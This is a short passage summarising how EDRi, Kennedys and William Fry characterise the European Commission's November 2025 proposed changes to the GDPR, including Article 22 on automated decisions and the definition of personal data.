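The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes the existing Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objects that the proposal would move away from this, while *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, describes the change as refining aspects of the article. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) lists a proposed change to the definition of personal data, which could affect whether the law covers scores stored without a user's name.
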